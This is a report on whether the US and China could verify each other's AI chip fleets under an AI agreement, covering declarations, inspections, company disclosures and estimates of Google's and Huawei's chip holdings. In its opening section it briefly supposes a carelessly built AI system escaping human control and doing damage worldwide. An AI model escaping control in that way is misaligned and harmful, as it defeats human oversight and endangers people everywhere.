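# Unequal transparency and the verification of US and Chinese AI chip fleets

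## What is the dispute about?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. Researchers have studied a more ambitious agreement that would limit or monitor how both countries develop advanced AI. Each government would then need a way to check on the other's companies, and could start with their AI accelerators, or AI chips. These processors are built for training and running AI models, and include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. A common objection is that the two countries could never do this on equal terms, because US technology companies disclose a great deal about themselves and Chinese ones disclose little.

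The strongest form of the objection is that if the US and Chinese governments promised to stay under the same limit, only the American promise would constrain anybody. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which hold very large numbers of AI chips, are publicly traded. They file audited accounts, their executives answer questions about data-centre spending every quarter, and they risk lawsuits if they mislead shareholders. Local planning boards, reporters and former employees reveal more, and an analyst in Beijing can read nearly all of it. Huawei, by contrast, has never listed its shares. Alibaba has, but both are state-linked firms, meaning companies that the state can steer through ownership, finance, procurement, party bodies or law, whether or not it owns them. If a US company broke the promise, Beijing would probably find out, perhaps from an American newspaper. If a Chinese company broke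 it with the state's help, Washington might learn nothing until a surprisingly powerful model appeared.

A promise of that kind could be worse than none. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Such restraint would also achieve little against some dangers. If a carelessly built system could escape human control and do damage worldwide, one country's caution would not protect it from another's mistake. Baker and colleagues see the same fear in domestic politics, where lawmakers in the US and China appear to have backed away from stricter rules to avoid falling behind.

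The objection combines three claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

- Outsiders already know, near enough, how many AI chips the large US companies hold.
- Outsiders do not know this about Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese firms.
- The difference prevents a reciprocal agreement, that is, one in which each side gives and receives comparable obligations, access or information.

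The argument depends mainly on the claim about reciprocity, which does not follow from the claims about what outsiders know. It also requires assuming that governments checking an agreement would have to rely on what companies already publish. But an agreement can produce new information if it obliges governments to hand over lists and admit inspectors, so a company that is opaque today might become checkable. A company that publishes hundreds of pages a year may also leave out the number an agreement would need, for example by reporting its capital spending in dollars but not its count of chips. People also disagree about what has to be comparable, since two countries could accept identical rules and end up with very different degrees of confidence in each other.

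### Why count chips?

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which chips called accelerators carry out in parallel. The Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022, can perform roughly a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If training a model takes 10²⁶ operations and the chips average 40 per cent of their top speed, the job takes about 290 days on 10,000 H100s and about 29 days on 100,000. A developer with few chips can wait longer, but not indefinitely, and the same chips also have to run experiments and serve the finished model to users. The number of chips a company holds therefore roughly limits how large a model it can train in a reasonable time and how many copies of that model it can run at once.

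Chips are also easier to count than the other things that go into AI. Someone can copy a model's files in minutes, and an engineer who knows a training method can take it abroad. But a hundred thousand AI chips fill large buildings and draw as much electricity as a small city. A few dozen chips in an office are harder to count, but the RAND study covers only large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of AI chips for multiple months.

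A ceiling on chips limits what AI can do only indirectly. Better training methods let developers get more from the same hardware, so the same ceiling may restrain them less from one year to the next. Baker and colleagues make a related point about any technical rule. Even if inspectors could prove that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, policymakers would need a separate analysis to tell whether the rule dealt with the danger they had in mind.

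A simple count of chips would mislead, because some are many times faster than others. Analysts therefore often convert counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), which measure computing power as a multiple of one Nvidia H100. For example, a hypothetical company with 60,000 chips half as fast as an H100 and 20,000 chips twice as fast has 60,000 × 0.5 + 20,000 × 2 = 70,000 H100e. The conversion matters a lot when one side's chips are individually weaker, since that side may have more chips but less computing power. The conversion is approximate, because two chips with the same arithmetic speed can differ in memory or in how well they work together in large groups, and their ranking can change with the task. The parties to an agreement would have to settle on a conversion table before they could compare totals.

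They would also have to settle whose chips to count. A fleet here means all the accelerators that one company owns or controls, wherever they are. For a hyperscaler, a company such as Google, Microsoft or Alibaba that runs very large data centres and cloud services, that includes chips at sites abroad. Rented chips are harder to assign. If a Chinese developer rents computing power from a data centre in a third country, one company owns the chips and another uses them, so two governments might both count them or both leave them out.

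### What would a government have to declare?

An agreement might only require each government to report how many chips its companies hold and where. It could instead cap the computing power a developer may use to train one model, or halt training of the most advanced models altogether. Chips missing from the count would make the statistics inaccurate under a reporting agreement, but under a halt, someone might be using them to train a forbidden model.

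All of these would probably rest on declarations. A declaration is a government's formal statement to another party of what it or its companies hold. It can be incorrect, meaning that something it lists is false, or incomplete, meaning that it leaves something out.

A hypothetical company called Halden has three data centres, which hold 30,000, 20,000 and 50,000 H100e. In one case, its government declares only the two smaller sites and gives accurate figures for both. Foreign inspectors count the chips there and find what was declared. The declaration is correct but incomplete, because it omits half of Halden's fleet, and counting chips at the two declared sites could not reveal the omission. In another case, the government declares all three sites but describes the chips in the largest as an older model with half the speed, so its 50,000 H100e are declared as 25,000. This declaration is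 complete but incorrect, and an inspector could discover the error by opening a few server racks at that site.

Baker and colleagues draw much the same line for the use of chips. In their scheme, verifiers check that a country's declared uses comply with the rules, and separately that it has no undeclared ones. To rule out undeclared uses, they must account for everything that happens inside known data centres and make sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. People who object that China is too closed for a chip agreement are mostly worried about hidden sites. Checking a declared building is comparatively simple if its owner lets inspectors in, but to rule out a secret one, verifiers need to know something about the rest of the country.

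Governments could draw on four sources of assurance.

Public records include company accounts, building permits, court filings, trade statistics and news reports. They cost little and can be used without anyone's permission, but how much they contain depends on what companies must publish by law and what else they choose to disclose. The case against a reciprocal agreement starts from the difference between the US and China in how much information is public. Baker and colleagues group public information with satellite images among the less robust supplements to their main methods.

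National technical means are the satellites, signals collection and other remote sensing that a state uses on its own to check another state without that state's help. Baker and colleagues count intelligence work in general, including human sources and cyber operations, as one of six possible layers of verification. Such work has precedents, and a country may be able to do it alone. But they rate its effectiveness as unclear and note that third parties would find the results harder to verify. A government that accused its rival on secret evidence might persuade few others.

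In on-site inspections, foreign or international inspectors visit declared or suspected sites, where they can count equipment and perhaps interview staff. A government could refuse a visit, but Baker and colleagues point out that the parties could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a breach. Inspections also involve a trade-off between transparency and security, because access sufficient to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can use. An inspector who walks through a data centre to count chips may learn how the owner arranges and cools them, or who the customers are.

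Technical checks use features built into the chips, or devices attached to them, to record what the chips do. US and Chinese researchers addressed the problem in a joint paper in November 2026, but the technology is not ready to be the only means of verifying an agreement. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could probably circumvent both the features and the devices until engineers make substantial progress.

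Of the four, only public records depend directly on how much companies disclose publicly. The other three might make up for limited disclosure, but a closed political system that keeps figures out of the newspapers may also be better at hiding a building or discouraging a whistleblower.

### Where do the talks between Washington and Beijing stand?

Neither government has reported negotiating any of these verification measures. Their talks in 2026 have covered communication between the two governments, warnings about accidents, and human control of weapons.

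A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that a recent round of trade consultations in the United States had included a dialogue on AI, the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi Jinping was then in Washington on a state visit, and Donald Trump had played down what the visit would achieve on AI. Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

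The visit did produce two agreements on AI. The governments established what the White House calls the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. They also agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it equally unclear what each side would have to tell the other. *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Xinhua, 2026) lists the same two AI items, the dialogue, with a further round in November, and the channel. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, warned that the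 dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which suggests that Washington has little interest in international inspectors.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Testing models is separate from counting chips, and a country could share its testing methods without disclosing any data centres.

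Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) from the news aggregator BigGo Finance. The same day he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

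The most specific result emerged a day later, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

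Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Both governments use the word "reciprocity" in their statements about the relationship. But as of early December 2026, neither has announced anything that would limit computing power, require anyone to declare a chip fleet, or let an inspector into a data centre. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and the unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting concerns tariffs.

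## How much do US companies reveal about their AI chips?

US securities law exists to protect investors, so it requires companies to publish what investors need to value a business. Every US company with listed shares files an annual report, the Form 10-K, with accounts checked by an outside auditor. It also files a shorter report with unaudited accounts, the Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of its financial year. These reports include what the company spent on buildings and equipment (its capital spending), what it owns and leases, and what it has promised to buy.

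An agreement on AI chips would need information on which types of chip a company holds, how many of each, where they are and perhaps what it uses them for. US securities law does not require a company to count its chips or identify the buildings that hold them.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, probably owns more AI computing power than any other firm, and outsiders can follow its spending closely. Its capital spending rose from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and it spent another $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). Its quarterly report of 28 October 2026 lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not yet started (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026).

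Alphabet publishes much less about the chips themselves. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for 2025, mentions GPUs and the company's own TPUs, including the seventh generation, Ironwood, but gives no number of either. The report groups servers, network equipment and data centres together as "technical infrastructure". In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), executives told investors that a new training chip, the TPU 8t, has three times Ironwood's processing power. That would help someone convert a count of chips into H100e, but they would still need the count.

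Outsiders cannot work out a company's AI computing power from its capital spending, because a dollar buys very different amounts of computing power depending on the chip. Nvidia sold its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, for about $25,000 each on average, so $1 billion buys about 40,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Google pays roughly $12,000 for an Ironwood chip, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so $1 billion buys about 83,000 Ironwood chips, or 190,000 H100e. Capital spending also covers land, buildings, cooling and ordinary servers, which company accounts do not separate from AI chips.

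Companies sometimes volunteer figures about their AI chips. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it had more than 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips in place. Meta announced in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, but never confirmed whether it had. Companies choose when to publish such figures and what to include, and they can stop publishing them.

### How do outsiders estimate Google's fleet?

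The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. The *Methodology* for its chip sales data explains how it estimates the number of Google's TPUs from Broadcom's accounts. Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, a US chip company that finishes the design and orders production from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. As a listed company, Broadcom gives its investors information about Google's chips that Google does not give its own.

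Epoch AI first estimates how much Google paid Broadcom. Broadcom earned almost exactly $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 financial year. Some of that came from networking equipment, but Broadcom's executives said custom AI processors made up about 65 per cent in one quarter. If that share held for the whole year, the processors brought in about $13 billion. Broadcom does not publish Google's share, but analysts put it at around 90 per cent, or about $12 billion.

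A second calculation gives a similar answer. In 2024 Broadcom sold $8–8.5 billion of custom processors, and Meta, its other main customer for them, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom. That leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. Google's total capital spending grew by roughly 75 per cent in 2025, and if its TPU spending grew at the same rate, TPU spending reached $12–13 billion. The two calculations are not fully independent, since both start from Broadcom's revenue, but their agreement makes a large error in this step less likely.

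Neither company publishes the price of a chip, so Epoch AI estimates it from the cost of making a TPU and Broadcom's profit. The manufacturing cost includes the processor, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and the power parts and assembly. If Broadcom keeps a fraction *m* of the selling price as gross profit, the price is the manufacturing cost divided by (1 − *m*). An Ironwood chip costs about $5,000 to make, so a margin of 60 per cent gives a price of 5,000 ÷ 0.4 = $12,500, close to Epoch AI's median of $12,000. But the margin could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 65 per cent, which would put the price between $10,000 and about $14,300. One semiconductor research firm estimated the price at only $8,000.

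Google also buys several kinds of TPU at once. Ironwood costs about three times as much as the v6e, which Google bought in large numbers in 2025, so the number of chips $12 billion buys depends heavily on the mix. The mix is one of the weakest parts of the estimate because Google and the press have published little about it, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with analysts and people who know the TPU programme.

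Epoch AI divides the spending by the average price to estimate the number of chips, which comes to roughly 2 million in each of 2024 and 2025. It converts these into H100e using each type's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, it runs the calculation many times, drawing each input at random from a plausible range, and reports the median and an interval that contains 90 per cent of the results.

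Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), published in April, estimated Google's fleet at around 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), published in September, gives a more precise total of 4.98 million H100e, with an interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million. TPUs account for 3.73 million of the total (3.07 to 4.55 million), or three quarters, and Nvidia chips for 1.23 million.

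The interval for the whole fleet is 1.6 million H100e wide. According to Epoch AI's median estimate, that is more computing power than Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was using for all its research and customers at the time.

The true uncertainty may be greater, because the interval reflects only the doubts that the modellers thought to include. In January 2026 Epoch AI changed its assumptions about the mix of TPUs and about Broadcom's margins after experts commented. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs rose by 36 per cent, while the estimated number of chips rose by about 5 per cent. If the same proportion applied to the current total, the old assumptions would give about 2.7 million H100e of TPUs, which is below the bottom of the current interval.

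Epoch AI made a similar estimate for Amazon, inferring from two large data centres that the company owned about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. When Amazon announced its own figure, Epoch AI cut the estimate to 1.4 million. Its careful first estimate of Amazon's main AI chip had been nearly 80 per cent too high, even though Amazon, like Google, is a listed company with audited accounts.

The public figure for Google is also old. Even the September documentation describes the end of 2025, and Google has bought many more chips since. *The AI ASIC Market, Part 1*, by Philpot and San Miguel, reports that Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was $8.4 billion in the first quarter of its 2026 financial year, 106 per cent more than a year earlier. Some analysts forecast that TPU production would double in 2026 to more than 4 million chips. Google's fleet must now be well above 5 million H100e,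 but how far above is unknown until somebody updates the model.

### Are Microsoft and Meta easier to check?

Microsoft and Meta buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia, which publishes more about its sales than Broadcom does. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also given unit figures of 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model, which works from revenue and prices, had produced estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million, each within about 15 per cent of Huang's figure.

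Dividing those chips among buyers is harder. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia does not publish each customer's share, so Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates, which imply about 21 per cent for Microsoft and 11 per cent for Meta in 2024. It then compares the implied purchases with each buyer's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 per cent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of its capital spending than in 2024, which seems unlikely because Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent.

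This check works less well for Google and Amazon, because their capital spending also pays for large numbers of chips they design themselves and, in Amazon's case, for warehouses. Even for Meta, it leaves considerable uncertainty. Epoch AI puts Meta's Nvidia chips at 1.84 million H100e, with an interval of 1.42 to 2.37 million, which is proportionally wider than the interval for Google's TPUs. This is because outsiders have to guess how Nvidia's output was split among buyers, whereas nearly all TPUs went to Google through 2025. As Epoch AI notes, its figures also leave out the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design themselves, though these are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's.

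Outsiders know most about CoreWeave, a much smaller listed company that does little except rent out AI chips. When it prepared to sell shares in 2025, it reported the electrical capacity of its data centres and that it had 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 and 250,000 at the end of 2024. Investors would have struggled to value the business without those figures. During 2025 it published only the electrical capacity each quarter, but outsiders could still estimate the number of GPUs because by then they knew roughly how much power each one needed.

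| Company | Estimated fleet at end of 2025 (million H100e) | 90 per cent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 | 4.25–5.85 | Revenue of Broadcom and Nvidia, chip prices, analysts |
| Meta | 2.31 | 1.87–2.84 | Nvidia's revenue, Meta's capital spending, analysts |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 0.81–0.87 | CoreWeave's own GPU counts and electrical capacity |

All three companies face the same securities law, but CoreWeave's interval is by far the narrowest because it published a count of chips. The large companies matter far more to an agreement, however. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

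### What do the accounts leave out?

Even a perfect count of the chips each company owns would not show who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts those chips under their owners. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's computing power for machine learning went to its cloud business in 2025. That business serves outside customers but also runs Google's own models for businesses. Google also rents capacity from other companies, including SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), an annotated transcript of an earnings call.

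It is much harder to estimate who uses chips than who owns them. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Google's most advanced models, ranges from 1.01 to 2.55 million H100 equivalents. An agreement that capped the computing power available to each developer would require this figure, which Alphabet has never given its investors.

Ownership is becoming harder to trace. Epoch AI could assign every TPU to Google through 2025 because Google had kept them all and rented them out. But Anthropic has since ordered $21 billion of Ironwood TPUs for itself, and Epoch AI expects it to own 10 to 20 per cent of the TPUs made in 2026. Google has also begun selling TPUs, and its executives expect the revenue to grow sharply in 2027. As more of Broadcom's chips go to other buyers, its revenue will become less useful for estimating Google's fleet.

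Joint ventures and financial guarantees complicate the count further. xAI shares ownership of one of its two large data centres in the Memphis area with outside investors, and Epoch AI expects the same arrangement for Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is building. Alphabet has promised to cover up to $98.5 billion in certain payments on other companies' data centres and power equipment if those companies default. After a default, Alphabet could take over the leases for its own use, according to its quarterly report for June (Alphabet, 2026). It is unclear from the accounts whether the chips in such a building would belong to Google's fleet.

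US companies disclose very little in their published accounts about where their chips are. Alphabet gives worldwide totals for its leases of "data centers, land, and offices throughout the world", which don't show how many chips are in Iowa or Finland. Epoch AI does not break down its ownership figures by country. Its separate database of large AI data centres, which draws on permits and satellite images, covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power.

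The accounts also don't show which chips are running. Sellers record revenue when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the chips may then take months to reach a data centre and start running. Epoch AI estimates that about 69 per cent of Google's fleet was operating at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares about 20 million H100e sold worldwide with perhaps 16 million in operation. Inspectors who counted only working chips could miss several million H100e in warehouses and unfinished buildings.

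Several leading developers were not publicly listed at the end of 2025, so they had no duty to publish accounts. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025, but did not make clear whether this covered only the computing equipment or the whole of each data centre. Epoch AI thinks it probably covered only the equipment, and converts the figure to 1.74 million H100e, with an interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

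The best figure for Anthropic's capacity came from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips, growth late in the year or an error in the memo could explain the discrepancy. Epoch AI therefore gives a wide interval for Anthropic, 0.84 to 1.72 million H100e.

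The estimate for xAI is tighter, even though it was also private at the time. Epoch AI puts xAI's computing power at 615,000 H100e, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000. Nearly all the chips xAI owned were at the two sites around Memphis, which outsiders could study directly. SpaceX has since listed its shares and must now publish accounts, but those may add little to what people already knew about its chips.

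Listed US companies are transparent about their finances but much less so about their chips. Their public accounts would let a Chinese analyst catch a gross lie in an American declaration but not a moderate one. Suppose Washington declared that Google had 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. The analyst could object that Broadcom's revenue implies about twice as many. But if Google really had 5 million and Washington declared 4.5 million, the declared figure would fall well inside Epoch AI's interval, and the accounts would not contradict it. The missing 500,000 H100e could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six days at 40 per cent of their top speed.

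## How much is known about the chips of Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese firms?

China's state-linked firms differ in ownership and in how much they publish, but none gives a full count of the AI chips it holds. Outsiders have therefore estimated how many chips China as a whole makes, buys, smuggles and rents. Some estimates are fairly precise, but few show which company has the chips.

### Who owns the companies, and what do they publish?

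Huawei designs the Ascend chips, the most widely used Chinese AI chips, and runs a cloud business on them. A holding company owns Huawei. The founder, Ren Zhengfei, owns about 1 per cent of the holding company, and a "trade union committee" owns the rest. More than 100,000 employees hold what Huawei calls virtual shares, which pay dividends and give them a vote for the representatives who choose the board.

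Huawei says it is employee-owned. Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke disputed that in a 2019 paper, *Who Owns Huawei?*, arguing that employees' virtual shares are only a contractual claim on profits and that the real shares belong to the union committee. Chinese trade unions belong to a national federation under the Communist Party, so if Huawei's committee works like an ordinary union, the company could count as effectively state-owned. Huawei replied that the union is a legal convenience with no role in running the business. Chinese law limited companies of its type to 50 shareholders, so the employees needed a single body to hold their stake.

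Nobody has established whether that condition holds, and it may matter less than it seems. Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that ownership is a poor guide to state influence in China, because large private firms depend on the state's favour much as state-owned firms do. The Wall Street Journal calculated in 2019 that Huawei had received up to $75 billion in state grants, credit, tax breaks and other support. Huawei rejected the figure. China's intelligence law requires every organisation to assist intelligence work when asked, and its company law provides for Communist Party branches inside private firms.

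Huawei publishes an annual report with audited results, and because it sells bonds in China, it also releases figures during the year. It reports revenue only for broad lines of business, without separating out Ascend chips. It is more open about what the chips can do. In September 2025 it published a three-year roadmap with detailed specifications. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares this roadmap with Nvidia's. Huawei even disclosed that the chips planned for 2026 had less processing power than the Ascend 910C it was already selling. But like Alphabet, Huawei does not publish a count of its chips.

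Alibaba is easier to follow because its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, it files annual reports with the US securities regulator, and US inspectors can review its audits. A partnership of senior managers nominates most of its directors. The state influences the company mainly through regulation. In 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion, and in 2023 a state internet fund took a 1 per cent stake in one of its media subsidiaries. Regulators also influence which chips such companies buy. In 2025 they banned purchases of two chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

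Alibaba's accounts give its capital spending, but not how many Nvidia chips it owns or how many of its own T-Head chips it has installed. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that T-Head has sold 470,000 chips to date. Because each is less powerful than an H100, they amount to only about 70,500 H100 equivalents (H100e). Some of the chips may have gone to companies other than Alibaba.

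Cambricon is a specialist chip designer listed in Shanghai. Its founder is the largest shareholder, and an investment arm of a state research institute within the Chinese Academy of Sciences also has a substantial stake. Cambricon publishes audited annual accounts and quarterly results. Because it does little besides design AI chips, its revenue is a better guide to its chip output than Huawei's or Alibaba's revenue is to theirs. Zakaria expects the prospectuses of other Chinese chip designers that plan to sell shares to reveal more about their shipments.

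SMIC manufactures most of China's advanced chips, including Huawei's. It is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and its largest shareholders are state-owned investors, though they do not hold a majority. SMIC publishes how many wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) it ships each quarter and how fully it uses its factories. It does not publish how many of those wafers are for Huawei's Ascend chips.

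Outsiders could in principle learn about Huawei's chips from SMIC's accounts, as they learn about Google's from Broadcom's, but the link is much looser. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's capacity could produce more than a million Ascend processors. A shift of that size would be hard to see in SMIC's company-wide total. Huawei is also equipping factories that SemiAnalysis believes it owns and operates itself, and once those produce Ascend chips, outsiders will learn even less from SMIC's accounts.

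### How many Ascend chips does Huawei make?

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Three months later SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000, about four times as many.

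The estimates are easier to compare in H100-equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's figures imply that an Ascend 910C has about 0.77 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, and the older 910B about 0.34 times. IFP counts in B300-equivalents, based on a newer Nvidia chip, and its totals imply that one B300 equals about 3.8 H100s.

| Estimate | Year covered | Ascend chips | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
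| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Up to 0.15 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000 | 0.55 |
| IFP's range from five sources, October 2025 | 2025 | Varies | 0.15–0.55 |
| IFP's range, October 2025 | 2026 | Varies | 0.23–0.61 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 2026 | 1.5 million | 0.88 |

The figure in the Commerce Department's row is based on every chip being a 910C, so it would be even lower if some were 910Bs. IFP's 2026 range is 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. The low end comes from SemiAnalysis, which expected Huawei's output to fall, and the high end from Bloomberg, which expected it to rise.

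Some of the disagreement is about what to count. An AI chip contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, packaged with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data. A 910B has one processor die and a 910C has two, so a million dies could become a million 910Bs or half a million 910Cs, or could be stored until memory is available. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but thought Huawei could finish only 805,000 chips.

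Even specialists mix these figures up. McGuire says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. SemiAnalysis's own article gives a similar figure, 250,000 to 300,000, but for the number of 910Cs that Chinese-made memory could support in 2026.

Analysts also have to guess the yield, the share of dies that work. IFP cites estimates of between 5 and 20 per cent for Ascend dies, compared with a likely 60 to 80 per cent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An analyst who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC had set aside for Huawei could still be wrong about the number of working dies by a factor of four.

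Besides the dies made by SMIC, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from Taiwan's TSMC through intermediaries, in violation of US export controls. SemiAnalysis says this stockpile sustained Huawei's production through 2024 and 2025. Kessler's figure may have been low because he was describing what China could manufacture, while SemiAnalysis counted every chip Huawei could assemble. IFP noted in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and Korean memory. The larger production figures at that time were based on models of factory capacity, not on teardowns of Ascends made wholly in China.

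By 2025 memory had become the main constraint. Chinese buyers had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the US announcement of new controls and the deadline for complying. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates how much of that memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. The 13 million stacks held 16 gigabytes each, or 208 million in all, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent, about 166 million. Making roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs would have used about 122 million gigabytes, assuming a fifth of packaging attempts failed. The remaining 45 million would support another 280,000 910Cs. If Huawei had received 70 per cent of the stacks, it would have enough left for only 150,000.

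Epoch AI's estimate of the number of 910Cs for 2026 rises to 430,000 when it includes memory that it thinks smugglers supplied in 2025. Here too, analysts rely on the accounts of foreign suppliers to learn about an unlisted Chinese company. Epoch AI infers the smuggled quantity from unusual jumps in the monthly revenue published by two Samsung distributors, and it calls the result highly speculative.

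The rest of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026 are two versions of the new Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects 240,000 with Chinese-made HBM, 80,000 with smuggled HBM, and 750,000 with a slower, more plentiful kind of memory. SemiAnalysis considered slower memory in 2025 and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then designed a chip around it, for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. That chip makes up half of Epoch AI's count, but SemiAnalysis's forecast, the most detailed one from 2025, left it out.

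For 2025 the higher figure now looks better supported. IDC, a market research firm, found that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in China that year, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* (2026). Epoch AI estimates 800,000. Its estimate is not fully independent of SemiAnalysis, because it uses SemiAnalysis's research on factories and memory, but IDC counted shipments after the fact.

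Market researchers disagree about how many AI chips Chinese firms ship in total. IDC counts 1.65 million shipped by Chinese vendors in 2025. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.12 million "high-end" chips for 2026, up 136 per cent, which implies only about 900,000 in 2025. The two firms may differ on how powerful a processor must be to count as an AI chip.

Estimates of Huawei's output have political consequences. Kessler was defending export controls when he gave his low estimate, though he also warned Congress against a "false sense of security". In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Estimates of Huawei's production capacity influenced that decision, according to press reports cited by the House Select Committee on China (2025) in a letter to the commerce secretary. People who want looser controls have a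 reason to prefer high estimates, and people who want to show that controls work have a reason to prefer low ones.

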